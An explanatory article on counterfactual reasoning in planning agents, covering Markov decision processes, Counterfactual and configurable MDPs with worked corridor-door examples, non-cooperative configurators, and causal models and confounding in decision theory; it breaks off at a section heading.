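# Counterfactual reasoning about alternative worlds by planning agents, and counterfactuals in decision theory

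## Planning under uncertainty and the question "what if the world were different?"

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how an agent should act over time when it cannot be sure what each action will lead to. The agent starts with a model of its world that gives a probability for every outcome of every action, and works out which way of acting does best by some measure of success. Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would happen if something were different. A planning agent can use it to ask how well it could do if the world had different rules, or what would happen if it took an option that it may not end up taking. The first question is fairly new in machine planning, while the second is older and belongs to philosophy and decision theory.

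Silva, Melo and Veloso (2018), in *What If the World Were Different?*, begin with a mobile robot in an office building. The robot is at its charging station when a user asks it to collect a package from the user's office. Two parallel corridors are separated by a wall that stops short of their far end. The station and the office are at the near end, on opposite sides of the wall. A door in the wall connects them, but it is usually shut and the robot cannot open it. Without the door, the robot must drive the length of its corridor, go round the end of the wall and drive back along the other side. The user could open the door, and might be glad to, since the robot would then arrive much sooner. But the user does not know where the robot is and expects the door to stay shut, so nobody opens it.

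CoBot, described in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010), is a robot of this kind. It accompanied visitors to their meetings and had no arms. Its software set its chance of opening a door by itself to zero, so it always asked a person to do it. Better hardware has reduced the need for help but not removed it. The humanoid robot tested in *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators* (Arlt, Reister and colleagues) can press lift buttons itself, but when somebody stands in front of the panel, it asks that person to move or to press the button. CoBot asks for help when it meets an obstacle. The robot in the corridor has a harder problem, because its plan never takes it through the door. To see that a request would be worth making, it has to compare its current plan with the plan it would have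 if the door were open.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, which for the robot are the places it can be, and a set of actions, such as moving one place up, down, left or right. Its transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the agent will be in state s′ next if it takes action a in state s. Its reward function gives a number r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, which is high for what the designer wants done and low or negative for what wastes time or does damage. Its discount factor γ (gamma), usually at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

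"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on the description of the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

In this model, the shut door is an entry in the transition function. When the robot is at the station and tries to move towards the office, it stays at the station with probability 1. The door is part of the environment because Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent. Even a robot's motors usually count as part of the environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, so the robot may have a perfect map that shows the shut door and still be unable to go through it.

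A policy, written π (pi), is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does, and the usual measure is the expected discounted sum of rewards. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Four rewards of 4 in a row add up to 16 if γ is 1, to 7.5 if γ is 0.5, and to 4 if γ is 0, when only the first one counts. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the rewards go on forever. Since outcomes are uncertain, the sum differs from one run to the next. The value of a policy in a state, V(s), is the probability-weighted average of the sum over all the ways things could go from that state.

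Nobody has to list all those ways. The value of a state equals the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, averaged over the places where it could land. This relation is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a policy that picks the single action π(s) in state s it reads

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. For the best achievable value, V∗, the same relation holds with the best action in place of the policy's action:

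V∗(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ].

A policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal. Every finite MDP has at least one such policy, and it does at least as well as any other policy from every state, so the agent never has to give up value in one state to gain it in another.

### A game with two states

*MDPs*, a set of Stanford CS221 lecture slides, describes a game small enough to solve on paper. The player is either "in" the game or at the "end", where nothing more happens and the value is 0. While in, the player can quit, which pays $10 and ends the game, or stay, which pays $4. If the player stays, the game ends with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3.

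Take γ = 1, which is safe here because a player who keeps staying is sure to reach the end sooner or later. Quitting at once is worth 10. For the policy of always staying, the Bellman equation is

V = 4 + (2/3)V + (1/3) × 0,

so a third of V is 4 and V is 12. Staying is better. The equation for the best value, V∗ = max{10, 4 + (2/3)V∗}, agrees: if V∗ is 12, both sides come to 12. If V∗ were 10, the right-hand side would be 10.67, because a player could stay once and quit afterwards, and already do better than 10.

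With thousands of states the algebra takes a lot of work, so a computer can instead start from a guess of 0 and apply the equation repeatedly. For the policy of staying, the guesses are then 4, 6.67, 8.44, 9.63 and so on, approaching 12.

The discount factor can change the best choice. With γ = 0.9, the value of always staying satisfies V = 4 + 0.6V, so V = 10, the same as the value of quitting. For any smaller γ, the player should quit.

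All of these comparisons between policies take as given the 2/3 chance that the game continues, which is part of the transition function. If the game continued with probability 1/2 instead, always staying would be worth 8, and the player should quit. If it continued with probability 3/4, always staying would be worth 16. The two options are worth the same when the probability is 0.6. So a change in the rules can alter both the best policy and its value, and a player who only compares staying with quitting under the actual odds will not discover either effect.

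Standard planning makes only that comparison. It varies the policy and holds the transition function, rewards and discount factor fixed. *Counterfactual MDPs* (Silva, 2021) describes the underlying assumption that, when planning, the agent treats the environment as able to change only as a direct result of its own actions. This seems harmless in the game, where the player cannot change the odds, but it is less harmless in the corridor, where a person a few metres away could change the transition function.

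Counterfactual reasoning differs from uncertainty about the rules. An agent often has to estimate its transition function from experience, and it considers many candidate worlds to find out which one is actual. The robot at the station may have nothing left to find out, but it still considers a world in which the door is open, even though it knows the door is shut.

### Learning that something is so, and supposing that it were

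Two notions of "if" run through the subject, and they are easy to confuse because everyday English uses the same word for both.

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that A deserves once one has learned that B is true. The textbook section *Conditional Probability* uses the weather: in a certain city it rains on 23 percent of days, and somebody who hears that a randomly chosen day was cloudy should revise that figure. To do so one divides the probability that both things hold by the probability of the thing learned,

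P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which makes sense only if P(B) is above zero. Suppose that 46 percent of days are cloudy and that it never rains from a clear sky. The chance of rain given cloud is then 0.23/0.46, or one half. Conditioning, as this kind of revision is called, discards the possibilities that the news rules out and rescales the rest. It applies whether or not B has any influence on A. Wet pavements raise the probability of rain just as clouds do.

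A counterfactual conditional is a statement of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) takes an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, "if I had struck this match, it would have lit", said of a match that nobody ever strikes. The speaker supposes that the match was struck, keeps much of the actual situation in place, such as the dry match head and the oxygen in the room, and works out what would follow. The speaker must also drop some facts, such as the fact that the match is unlit, to get the right answer. Goodman found it very hard to state in general which facts to keep and which to drop without relying on further counterfactuals, and later theories still have to deal with this problem.

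Two sentences about President Kennedy's murder show the difference between the two notions. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because we know that somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, because Oswald seems to have acted alone. The first sentence works much like conditioning, in that it adds new information to everything already known, including that Kennedy was murdered. In the second, whether Kennedy was murdered depends on what Oswald did.

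Despite the name, a counterfactual can have a true "if" clause. A doctor may say that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he shows now, and mean this as evidence that Jones took arsenic. This matters for decisions because a deliberating agent does not yet know which option it will choose, so it cannot know which of its suppositions are contrary to fact.

The notation of MDPs hides the distinction. Sutton and Barto remark that the bar in P(s′ | s, a) comes from conditional probability, although in their dynamics function it serves only as a reminder that there is one distribution for each choice of state and action. If a player in the two-state game is certain to stay, the probability of quitting is zero, so probabilities conditional on quitting are undefined. The transition function still has an entry for quitting, and the player needs that entry to see that staying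 is better. In this use the entry amounts to the counterfactual that if the player quit, the game would end.

### The two questions

The rest of the subject stems from two questions. One is what an agent should do if the dynamics of its world could be different. Some configurations of the world would allow better policies than the present one, but creating them may take effort, often someone else's, and the agent has to weigh the gain against that effort. Silva worked on this question with various co-authors between 2018 and 2020. The 2018 paper with the corridor robot set out the problem and a method for it. Silva, Farina and colleagues (2019) studied the joint choice of a transition function and a policy theoretically in *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Analysis of Configurable MDPs*, and Silva named the problem Counterfactual MDP in a doctoral thesis of August 2020.

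The other question is what "would happen if" means when an agent compares its own options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether or not they will pass the exam, so they should not study. The student mistakenly holds the result fixed while varying the act, although the result depends on the act. Comparing the probability of passing given that one studies with the probability given that one does not gives the right advice here. But conditional probabilities don't distinguish an act that helps produce a good outcome from one that is only evidence of it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

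Robert Stalnaker, who in 1968 had published an account of when counterfactual conditionals are true, applied them to this problem in a May 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, later published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He proposed weighing each possible outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I did this, that would happen", instead of the conditional probability of the outcome given the act. He argued that deliberation compares what will happen if one acts with what would happen if one did something else. If an act is merely evidence for a desirable state, he wrote, "only an ostrich" would treat that as a reason to perform it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978 and distinguished causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, from evidential decision theory, which evaluates it by how good the news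 of its performance would be. In 1981, Lewis published a version of the causal theory that does not use probabilities of conditionals. Causal decision theorists still disagree about which formulation is best, and some of their opponents reject the advice common to all of them.

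## Treating the world's dynamics as something to choose

In their 2018 paper, Silva and colleagues represent the different dynamics an agent's world could have as a set of possible configurations, Θ. Each configuration θ (theta) has its own transition function, Pθ, but the states, actions, rewards and discount factor stay the same. Each configuration therefore gives a complete MDP with its own optimal policy. A configuration can be something simple, such as whether a door is open, or a continuous quantity, such as the position of a cup that a robot has to fill with water.

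The value of a configuration is what the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible there:

J(θ) = Σ μ₀(s) V∗θ(s),

where μ₀(s) is the probability that the agent starts in state s, and V∗θ is the best achievable value under Pθ. The starting state matters here in a way that it does not in ordinary planning, because no single configuration need be best from every state. If a builder can put only one door in a long wall, the best place for it depends on where the robot's journeys begin.

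The effort of changing the world enters as C(θ), the cost of moving from the original configuration θ₀ to θ. The problem is to find the θ in Θ that maximises

F(θ) = J(θ) − C(θ).

If leaving the world alone costs nothing, the agent can always keep θ₀, and a change is worth making only if it costs less than J(θ) − J(θ₀). This comparison assumes that cost and reward have the same unit. Silva and colleagues leave whoever sets up the problem to decide how much of the robot's time is worth a user's walk to the door. In their water-pouring task, the cost was proportional to how far someone had to move the cup. At the highest cost they tried, the best plan for two of the twelve starting positions was to leave the cup where it was, even though pouring was not worth attempting there.

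### Configurable MDPs and Counterfactual MDPs

Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, arrived at a similar problem independently. Their configurable MDP replaces the fixed transition function with a set of transition functions that someone can bring about, and it includes a set of policies the agent can follow. Solving it means finding the pair of transition function and policy with the highest expected return. The set of policies matters because two agents with different abilities may do best in different environments, even on the same task. Their examples include a driver who can choose a car's tyres and engine settings, and a teaching program with adjustable difficulty. Either the agent or an outside supervisor may configure the environment.

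The problem Metelli and colleagues define does not penalize changes to the environment. They note that changing an environment is usually more expensive and more constrained than changing a policy, but their definition includes only the constraint, as a set of available transition functions. Leaving out the expense amounts to deciding beforehand which changes are acceptable. Such a planner would have the corridor door opened however small the gain and however far the user had to walk.

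The names do not consistently mark this difference, since Silva and colleagues used "configurable MDP" in 2019 for the version with a cost, before Silva renamed it "Counterfactual MDP". In both versions, the configuration is set before the agent starts acting and stays fixed while it acts.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) use "counterfactual" more broadly, to mean changing any part of a planning task, including its goals and starting state. Their survey is mainly about classical planning, in which each action has a single known result. Researchers in that field have altered the available actions to make impossible tasks possible or to restrict what an agent can do. According to the survey, none of them has done so to reduce plan cost, and the work on configurable MDPs, in a neighbouring field, is the exception.

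### The corridor, worked out

The smallest version of the corridor has four squares. The robot starts at A, in the top left, and the office B is directly below it, behind the door. Square X₁ is to the right of A, and X₂ is below X₁, next to B. The robot can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Every action earns −1, except staying at B, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Let θ run from 0, for a shut door, to 1, for one that is fully open. Silva and colleagues take θ to be the probability that the robot gets through on any one attempt:

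Pθ(B | A, down) = θ and Pθ(A | A, down) = 1 − θ,

with the same probabilities for going up from B to A. The robot has two sensible policies. It can go round, by moving right, down and left, which is worth

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71

whatever the state of the door. Or it can push at the door until it gets through. Call the value of pushing W. A push costs 1. If it fails, the robot is back where it began, one step later, and if it succeeds there is nothing more to pay. So

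W = −1 + 0.9(1 − θ)W, which gives W = −1/(1 − 0.9(1 − θ)).

J(θ) is the larger of −2.71 and W.

| θ | Value of pushing | Value of going round | J(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| 0.2 | −3.57 | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| 0.4 | −2.17 | −2.71 | −2.17 |
| 0.5 | −1.82 | −2.71 | −1.82 |
| 1 | −1 | −2.71 | −1 |

The two policies are worth the same when 1 − 0.9(1 − θ) equals 1/2.71, at a θ of about 0.3. Below that point the robot ignores the door, so opening it a little gains the user nothing. Silva and colleagues point out that this range, where the value stays flat, also hinders methods that look for better worlds by trying small changes.

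Opening the door fully raises the robot's value from −2.71 to −1, so it is worth doing if the penalty for opening it is below 1.71. Opening it partway can be better still if the penalty rises with θ. Suppose opening the door by θ carries a penalty of 1.5θ. Opening it fully then gives −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, while opening it three quarters of the way gives −1.29 − 1.125, or about −2.42. Both are better than the −2.71 from leaving it shut.

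A longer corridor makes the door more valuable. If each side has ten squares, the way round takes 19 steps and is worth −8.65. Opening the door is then worth up to 7.65, and the robot does better to try the door than to go round even if it opens on only 2 percent of pushes. But because of discounting, even an endless detour is worth −10, so with these rewards no robot should give up 9 or more in reward for a door.

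### Uncertainty about the dynamics

Sets of transition functions were in use before anyone proposed to choose from them. In an MDP with imprecise probabilities, the designer knows only that the true transition function belongs to some set. A bounded-parameter MDP is a special case that gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. As Metelli and colleagues describe, a common response is to look for a robust policy, meaning one that does best under the worst transition function in the set. If J(P, π) is the expected return of policy π under transition function P, the robust planner solves

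max over π of min over P of J(P, π),

while the solver of a configurable MDP looks for

max over π and P of J(P, π).

Suppose the robot has no idea how far open the door is. In the worst case the door is shut, and a robot that kept pushing would get −10, so the robust policy is to go round. If the robot knows that θ is at least 0.35, pushing is worth at least −2.41, and the robust policy is to push. In both cases the door's position is already fixed, and the robot chooses only its policy. Causal decision theorists assign probabilities to what Lewis called dependency hypotheses, which fully specify how the things an agent cares about depend on its acts. The agent also doesn't choose which of these hypotheses is true.

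The comparison is closer if the planner is optimistic and assumes the best transition function in the set instead of the worst. Silva and colleagues note that optimistic planning in a bounded-parameter MDP solves the same optimisation problem as some configurable MDPs without a cost. It cannot cover all of them, because each probability varies separately within its own limits. A door could then be more open from one side than from the other, whereas in the corridor a single θ governs both directions.

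Even where optimistic planning and a Counterfactual MDP produce the same number, it has a different meaning in each. An optimistic robot facing a door that may be open or shut computes −1 and starts pushing. If the door is shut, it pushes for ever and gets −10. In a Counterfactual MDP, −1 is what the robot would get after somebody had opened the door. Maximising over worlds is reasonable only if someone can bring about the best one.

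### Actions that change the world

Silva and colleagues argue, on conceptual and computational grounds, against replacing the new kind of problem with an ordinary planning problem in which the robot has an extra action, such as "have the door opened".

Their conceptual objection is that changes to the world are often beyond the agent's abilities. The robot cannot open the door, so its list of actions would include one that it cannot perform and does not need in order to reach the office. This is a strong objection to an action called "open the door", but a weaker one to "ask the user to open the door", which a robot can do and CoBot did. The fact that the robot could reach the office without the action is also a weak objection, since the same is true of any shortcut.

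The computational objection is that the state now has to record each door as well as the robot's position, because a door that somebody has opened should stay open. Each door that can be either open or shut doubles the number of states, so a corridor with 40 squares and ten doors has 40,960. If doors can be partly open, the states become continuous, which makes planning much harder. A Counterfactual MDP keeps the 40 states and adds ten numbers to choose. Choosing them well can still be difficult, because the general problem is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to solve every case.

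Making the setting of the world part of each action, to save the memory, changes the problem. The robot would then choose "down, with the door at 0.8" in one step. Srivastava (2026) explains the difference in *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning*, using an example in which messages hop between flying relays on their way to a destination. An engineer must choose both the rule for routing messages and the positions of the relays, which then stay put. If each action included relay positions, an unrestricted policy could choose different ones in every state, as if the relays jumped to the ideal spot for each hop. To get the original problem back, one has to forbid policies that vary the setting from state to state.

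The two approaches can agree exactly, though, if the state includes a memory of θ. This larger MDP adds a stage, without discounting, before the robot sets off. In that stage the robot picks θ once, before its starting position is known, and receives a reward of −C(θ). Every later state records θ. The best value in this MDP is the maximum of J(θ) − C(θ).

*Learn to Change the World* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same structure, with two MDPs, one above the other. The lower MDP is an ordinary task, and the states of the upper MDP are the lower one's possible transition functions. At the start of each episode, the agent takes a "model-changing action" b, which turns the current transition function P into a new one, P′, with probability Q(P′ | P, b). Its reward in the upper MDP is the expected best value of the task under the new transition function, minus the cost of the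 action. If there is only one episode and the result of the action is certain, this reward is J − C.

Silva's formulation is therefore a considerable convenience, but it cannot achieve a higher value than the extra actions can. The extra actions can even express more, because a robot could try the door first and ask for help only if that failed, while a Counterfactual MDP fixes the configuration in advance.

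To add an action to an MDP, however, one must give the probability of each result in each state, which requires some account of how the change would come about. Computing J(θ) requires no such account, because the question is only what would happen if the world were different, whether or not any action could make it so. For example, an architect can work out how much faster deliveries would be if a solid wall had a door before anyone knows who would build the door, or whether anyone could.

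### Changes that may not turn out as planned

A Counterfactual MDP takes for granted that the agent gets exactly the world it chose. Silva came to see this as a weakness, since a user may not come to the door, or may put the cup down slightly to one side of the right place. The thesis therefore adds a second model, Stochastic Outcomes Counterfactual MDPs. In this model the result of a change follows a probability distribution, and the agent reasons about the distribution's parameters and can control them. If φ (phi) stands for those parameters, and the agent finds out which world it is in before choosing a policy, the expected value of the attempt is

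the average of J(θ), with θ drawn from the distribution that φ specifies,

from which one subtracts the cost of the attempt.

This average differs from the value of the average world. Take a door that lets the robot through on 40 percent of pushes. It has a θ of 0.4, and the table gives its value as −2.17. Now suppose that the user has a 40 percent chance of getting the door fully open and that otherwise it stays shut, and that the robot can see the result before it sets off. It goes through if the door is open and round if it is not, so its value is

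0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−2.71) = −2.03.

In both cases, a first push by the robot would succeed with probability 0.4. A planner that averaged the open and shut worlds into one transition function would treat the cases as the same and get −2.17 for both.

Much of the difference comes from seeing the result in advance. If the robot had to push to find out, it would go through at once with probability 0.4, and otherwise lose a step before going round. The expected value would be about −2.46, which is better than going round straight away but worse than either of the other cases.

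The order reverses at a probability of about 47 percent, where the two doors are worth the same. At 50 percent, the unreliable door is worth −1.82 and the door that is either open or shut is worth −1.86, even when the robot can see its state in advance. An unreliable door gives the robot a new chance with every push, and once that chance is high enough, the repeated tries are worth more than knowing the result beforehand. At low probabilities the robot doesn't use an unreliable door at all, while a small chance of a fully open door always has some value.

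These numbers affect how much the robot should give up to try to open the door. The 40 percent chance of a fully open door, seen in advance, is worth up to 0.68 to the robot, compared with 1.71 for a certain opening. Lu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot puts stepping stones in a fast river. The current may wash a stone away, so the action leads to one of several possible rivers. Their agent can act again at the start of a later episode, so it can also take into account the chance to replace a lost stone.

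### When somebody else configures the world

So far, the party that changes the world has wanted what the agent wants. *Configurable Environments in Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, 2022) calls this party the configurator and gives it its own reward function, which may differ from the agent's. A racing driver and the track engineer who adjusts the car have the same reward function because both want fast laps. A supermarket owner, however, arranges the shelves so that customers buy more, while the customers may want to find a few things quickly and leave.

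*Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) defines a version of the problem for such cases. The configurator first picks a transition function p from a finite set. The agent then follows a policy that is best for its own reward function under p. The configurator looks for the p that best serves its own reward function, given how the agent will respond. The solution is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The agent may have several equally good policies that differ in their value to the configurator, and the paper breaks such ties in the configurator's favour.

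One of their test problems is a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the middle of the left side, and its goal is to reach an exit in the middle of the right side in as few moves as possible. The configurator receives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the central square, where it controls an obstacle that blocks a move towards the exit with probability p.

A simplified version, with no time limit and no other source of failure, illustrates the configurator's problem. From the central square, pushing towards the exit takes 1/(1 − p) moves on average, and going round takes three. If p is below 2/3, the agent pushes, and a stronger obstacle keeps it in the centre longer. If p is above 2/3, the agent does not push and spends at most one step in the centre. The configurator does best at exactly 2/3, where the agent is indifferent and, under the tie-breaking rule, stays for three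 steps on average. If ties went against the configurator, it would have to set p slightly lower.

If the two reward functions are direct opposites, the configurator chooses the worst available environment for the agent. Ramponi and colleagues observe that the agent's equilibrium policy is then robust. In the corridor, a hostile doorkeeper would keep the door shut, and the robot would get −2.71, the same as a robust planner that knew nothing about the door.

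The supermarket owner does not know exactly what customers want, so the configurator has to learn. In each episode it tries one configuration and watches what the agent does. Its regret is the total reward it has lost by not using the best configuration from the start. A standard method called UCB1 treats the configurations like slot machines with unknown payouts and tracks the average reward from each. Its regret grows without limit, as the logarithm of the number of episodes.

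Ramponi and colleagues get a better result by using the configurator's observations of the agent's behaviour. Their first algorithm records which action the agent takes the first time the agent reaches a given state at a given step under a given configuration. Where it has no record, the algorithm assumes that the agent will do what suits the configurator best, and it tries the configuration that looks best on that basis. One observation of each situation is enough because the agent always responds to a configuration in the same way. The expected regret therefore stays below a fixed limit however many episodes there are. The limit is proportional to M H³ S² ρ, where M is the number of configurations, H the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, and ρ (rho) a factor that equals 1 if the agent never randomises.

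The second algorithm also receives noisy observations of the agent's rewards. Because the agent's reward function is the same in every configuration, what the configurator learns in one helps it predict behaviour in the others. Its regret therefore has a bound that does not grow with the number of configurations, provided that the agent has some minimum chance of visiting every state in each of them. In the grid, the regret of both algorithms levelled off while UCB1's kept rising, and the second algorithm stopped choosing inferior configurations within 500 episodes.

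Over hundreds of episodes, a supermarket would have to rearrange its shelves hundreds of times. Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge that reconfiguring an environment usually costs more than learning a policy, but they leave this cost out because it would make the problem harder. Bounded regret is therefore less reassuring to a configurator that has to pay for every trial.

The analysis also depends on what the agent knows. Metelli considers the Stackelberg equilibrium suitable for an agent that is unaware of the configurator and takes each new layout as given. For an agent that is aware of the configurator, Metelli suggests a Nash equilibrium, in which neither party could gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplified grid, the configurator does worse under the Nash equilibrium. If the agent were going to push through the centre, the configurator would want to raise p above 2/3,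 and an agent that expects this will not push. The configurator then gets at most one step in the central square, compared with an average of three when it sets the obstacle first.

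## How changing the dynamics differs from conditioning on an action

A Counterfactual MDP gives a value to a world in which the door is open, although the door is actually shut. Computing that value requires deciding what else would be different there and what would stay the same. Structural causal models make this decision explicit. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the version now standard in AI, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses it to describe the environments in which agents learn.

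A structural causal model contains the variables of interest and some background variables, or noise, whose values come from outside the model with given probabilities. Each variable of interest has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and the noise. Each equation describes a separate mechanism and runs only from causes to effect. Given the values of the noise, the equations determine all the other variables.

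Suppose that an office door is unlocked on 30 percent of days and keeps its state all day. A light on the lock shows staff whether the door is unlocked, and they push it only when it is. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, and the noise N is 1 on 30 percent of days, the model is

Unlocked = N
Push = Unlocked
Through = Push × Unlocked.

### Four operations on one door

A log records whether anyone pushed the door each day and whether they got through, but not what the light showed. Pushing worked every time, so

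P(Through = 1 | Push = 1) = 0.3/0.3 = 1.

This is conditioning, which leaves all three equations unchanged and discards the 70 percent of days on which nobody pushed. The remaining days are those on which the door was unlocked, so learning of a push also raises the probability that the door was unlocked from 0.3 to 1.

A robot that cannot see the light and pushes every day does not follow the staff's rule. To represent it, one replaces the equation Push = Unlocked with Push = 1 and leaves the other equations as they are. Pearl's notation for this is do(Push = 1), and "do" is known as the do-operator. The new model gives

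P(Through = 1 | do(Push = 1)) = 0.3.

The probability that the door is unlocked stays at 0.3, because the lock's equation does not mention pushing.

One can also see the difference by multiplying probabilities. The probability that the door is unlocked and somebody pushes it and gets through is

P(unlocked) × P(push | unlocked) × P(through | push, unlocked) = 0.3 × 1 × 1.

Conditioning keeps all three factors and divides by the probability of a push, 0.3. The do-operator deletes the middle factor, which describes how staff decide to push, and requires no division.

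Suppose somebody removes the lock. The lock's equation becomes Unlocked = 1, and a robot that pushes always gets through. The staff's rule is the same, but following it now means pushing every day, so they get through every day instead of on 30 percent of days. Replacing one mechanism can therefore change how people behave without changing the rule they follow.

Setting an action also replaces a mechanism, the one that produces the action. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise treat policies as rules that replace whatever determined the action before. In these terms, an ordinary planner compares different replacements for the action's equation, while a Counterfactual MDP also compares replacements for equations that belong to the environment.

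The last operation replays a particular day. Suppose the robot pushed this morning and failed, and we want to know whether a second push would have worked. The failure shows that N was 0 today, so we keep that value, set Push to 1 again and recompute the result, which is 0. The do-operator alone would give 0.3, because it describes a day we know nothing about yet. We can also replay the day with a different mechanism. For example, if somebody had removed the lock last night, this morning's push would have worked. Here a single failure reveals the noise exactly, but most episodes leave some uncertainty about it, and replaying them takes more elaborate methods.

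| Operation | What stays fixed | What may vary | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on a push | Every equation and the noise probabilities | Which days count | 1 |
| Setting the push | The equations for the lock and for getting through, and the noise probabilities | What makes the push happen | 0.3 |
| Removing the lock, for a robot that always pushes | The equation for getting through, the robot's rule and the noise probabilities | What determines whether the door is unlocked | 1 |
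| Replaying a failed push | The equations for the lock and for getting through, and today's noise | Whether the robot pushes again | 0 |

Conditioning on a push and removing the lock give the same number, but conditioning only selects the days when the door was unlocked anyway, while removing the lock leaves it unlocked every day. Reading the log therefore doesn't help a robot get through the door, but if its user removes the lock, the robot can also get through on the other 70 percent of days.

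Bareinboim and colleagues arrange such questions in a hierarchy with three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Conditioning is in the seeing layer, setting an action or replacing a mechanism is in the doing layer, and replaying an episode is in the imagining layer. In general, the answers to all the questions in one layer do not determine the answers in the layer above.

### Transition probabilities and logged data

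The transition function of an MDP is written like a conditional probability, but a planner uses it to compare actions that the agent would set itself, so the planner needs P(s′ | s, do(a)). The distinction causes no trouble if a designer who knows how the environment works writes down the function. It matters when the designer estimates the function from a log of someone else's actions, because the frequencies in a log are conditional probabilities. These can differ from the probabilities the planner needs if an unrecorded common cause, or confounder, affects both the action and its result. The state of the lock is a confounder here because it determines both whether staff push and whether pushing works.

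The mistake can lead to much worse results. In the four-square corridor, a robot that took its transition function from the staff's log would expect to get −1 by pushing. If it never revised its model, it would push all day whenever the door was locked and get −10. Its average over all days would be −7.3, compared with −2.71 for always going round.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the worse treatment looks better in the logged data. Patients' ages, U, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients with U of at least 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone else. With treatment 0, a patient recovers if U is below 0.4, and with treatment 1 only if U is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is between 0 and 0.4. Treatment 0 is better, but only the oldest patients receive it, and none of them recover. If Δ is 0.1, the recorded recovery rates are 0 percent for treatment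 0 and 37.5 percent for treatment 1. If everybody received the same treatment, the rates would be 40 percent for treatment 0 and 30 percent for treatment 1.

Their other example is an MDP in which a shop's stock is either full or empty, and a manager decides each day whether to order more. An unrecorded operating error affects the order, that day's profit and the next day's stock. In the log, when the stock is empty and the manager orders nothing, the stock is full the next day 10 percent of the time. If an automated system made the same decision independently of the error, the figure would be 82 percent. The equations are artificial, with an "error" on nine days out of ten, but they show how much a planner can miss by relying on a log. A system that orders exactly when the stock is full would earn 0.82 a day on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 8.2 in total, compared with 1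 for the manager. A planner that relied on the log would have no reason to choose this policy, because every combination of stock and order in the log earns 0.1 a day on average, which makes all policies look equally good.

Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that a transition function and a reward function describe only one layer of the hierarchy, either seeing or doing. The standard definition of an MDP does not specify which one.

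Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent that learns from its own actions usually avoids the problem. In online reinforcement learning, an agent learns a good policy from rewards while acting in the environment. They rely on the standard result that, in a causal model, conditioning on an action gives the same probabilities as setting it if the conditions include all the action's direct causes. In their view, an online agent has access to the causes of its own actions, so no hidden factor can influence both what it does and what it receives. A robot that pushes the door every day will find that pushing works 30 percent of the time, which is the right figure for planning.

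Offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of data, is safe if the learner has the same observations as whoever acted. Schulte and Poupart mention the first stage of AlphaGo's training, which used Go games between human experts. The whole board is visible in Go, so the program could see the positions on which the experts based their moves. By contrast, a hockey coach who studies a player's shots may not know about an injury that affects both the player's decision to shoot and the chance of scoring.

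Adding the light to the staff's log would remove the confounding at the door. The log would then show that pushing an unlocked door always works, but not what happens when someone pushes a locked one, because it would still contain no pushes on locked days. An online agent can try such actions for itself.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that an agent knows what drives its decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that people often do not. Software can have the same problem if one part chooses actions and another learns from them. For example, a robot's controller might choose the door more often when the battery is low, and a low battery might also make the robot push more weakly. If the learning program does not receive the battery level, then the battery level is a confounder in the robot's own experience. The assumption is also open to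 question in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has set the payoffs according to a forecast of the agent's choice.

Even a transparent agent cannot answer every question from experience. Schulte and Poupart distinguish the question "What if I had taken a shot instead of making a pass?" from the same question asked by a player who knows that the pass led to no goal. An online agent can answer the first question from ordinary conditional probabilities, but it also needs a causal model to answer the second. Similarly, a robot that has tried the door once a day for a year knows that pushing works 30 percent of the time. If today's push failed, the robot must also know that the lock keeps its state all day to know that a second push would have failed too.

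### Learning that the door is unlocked and unlocking it

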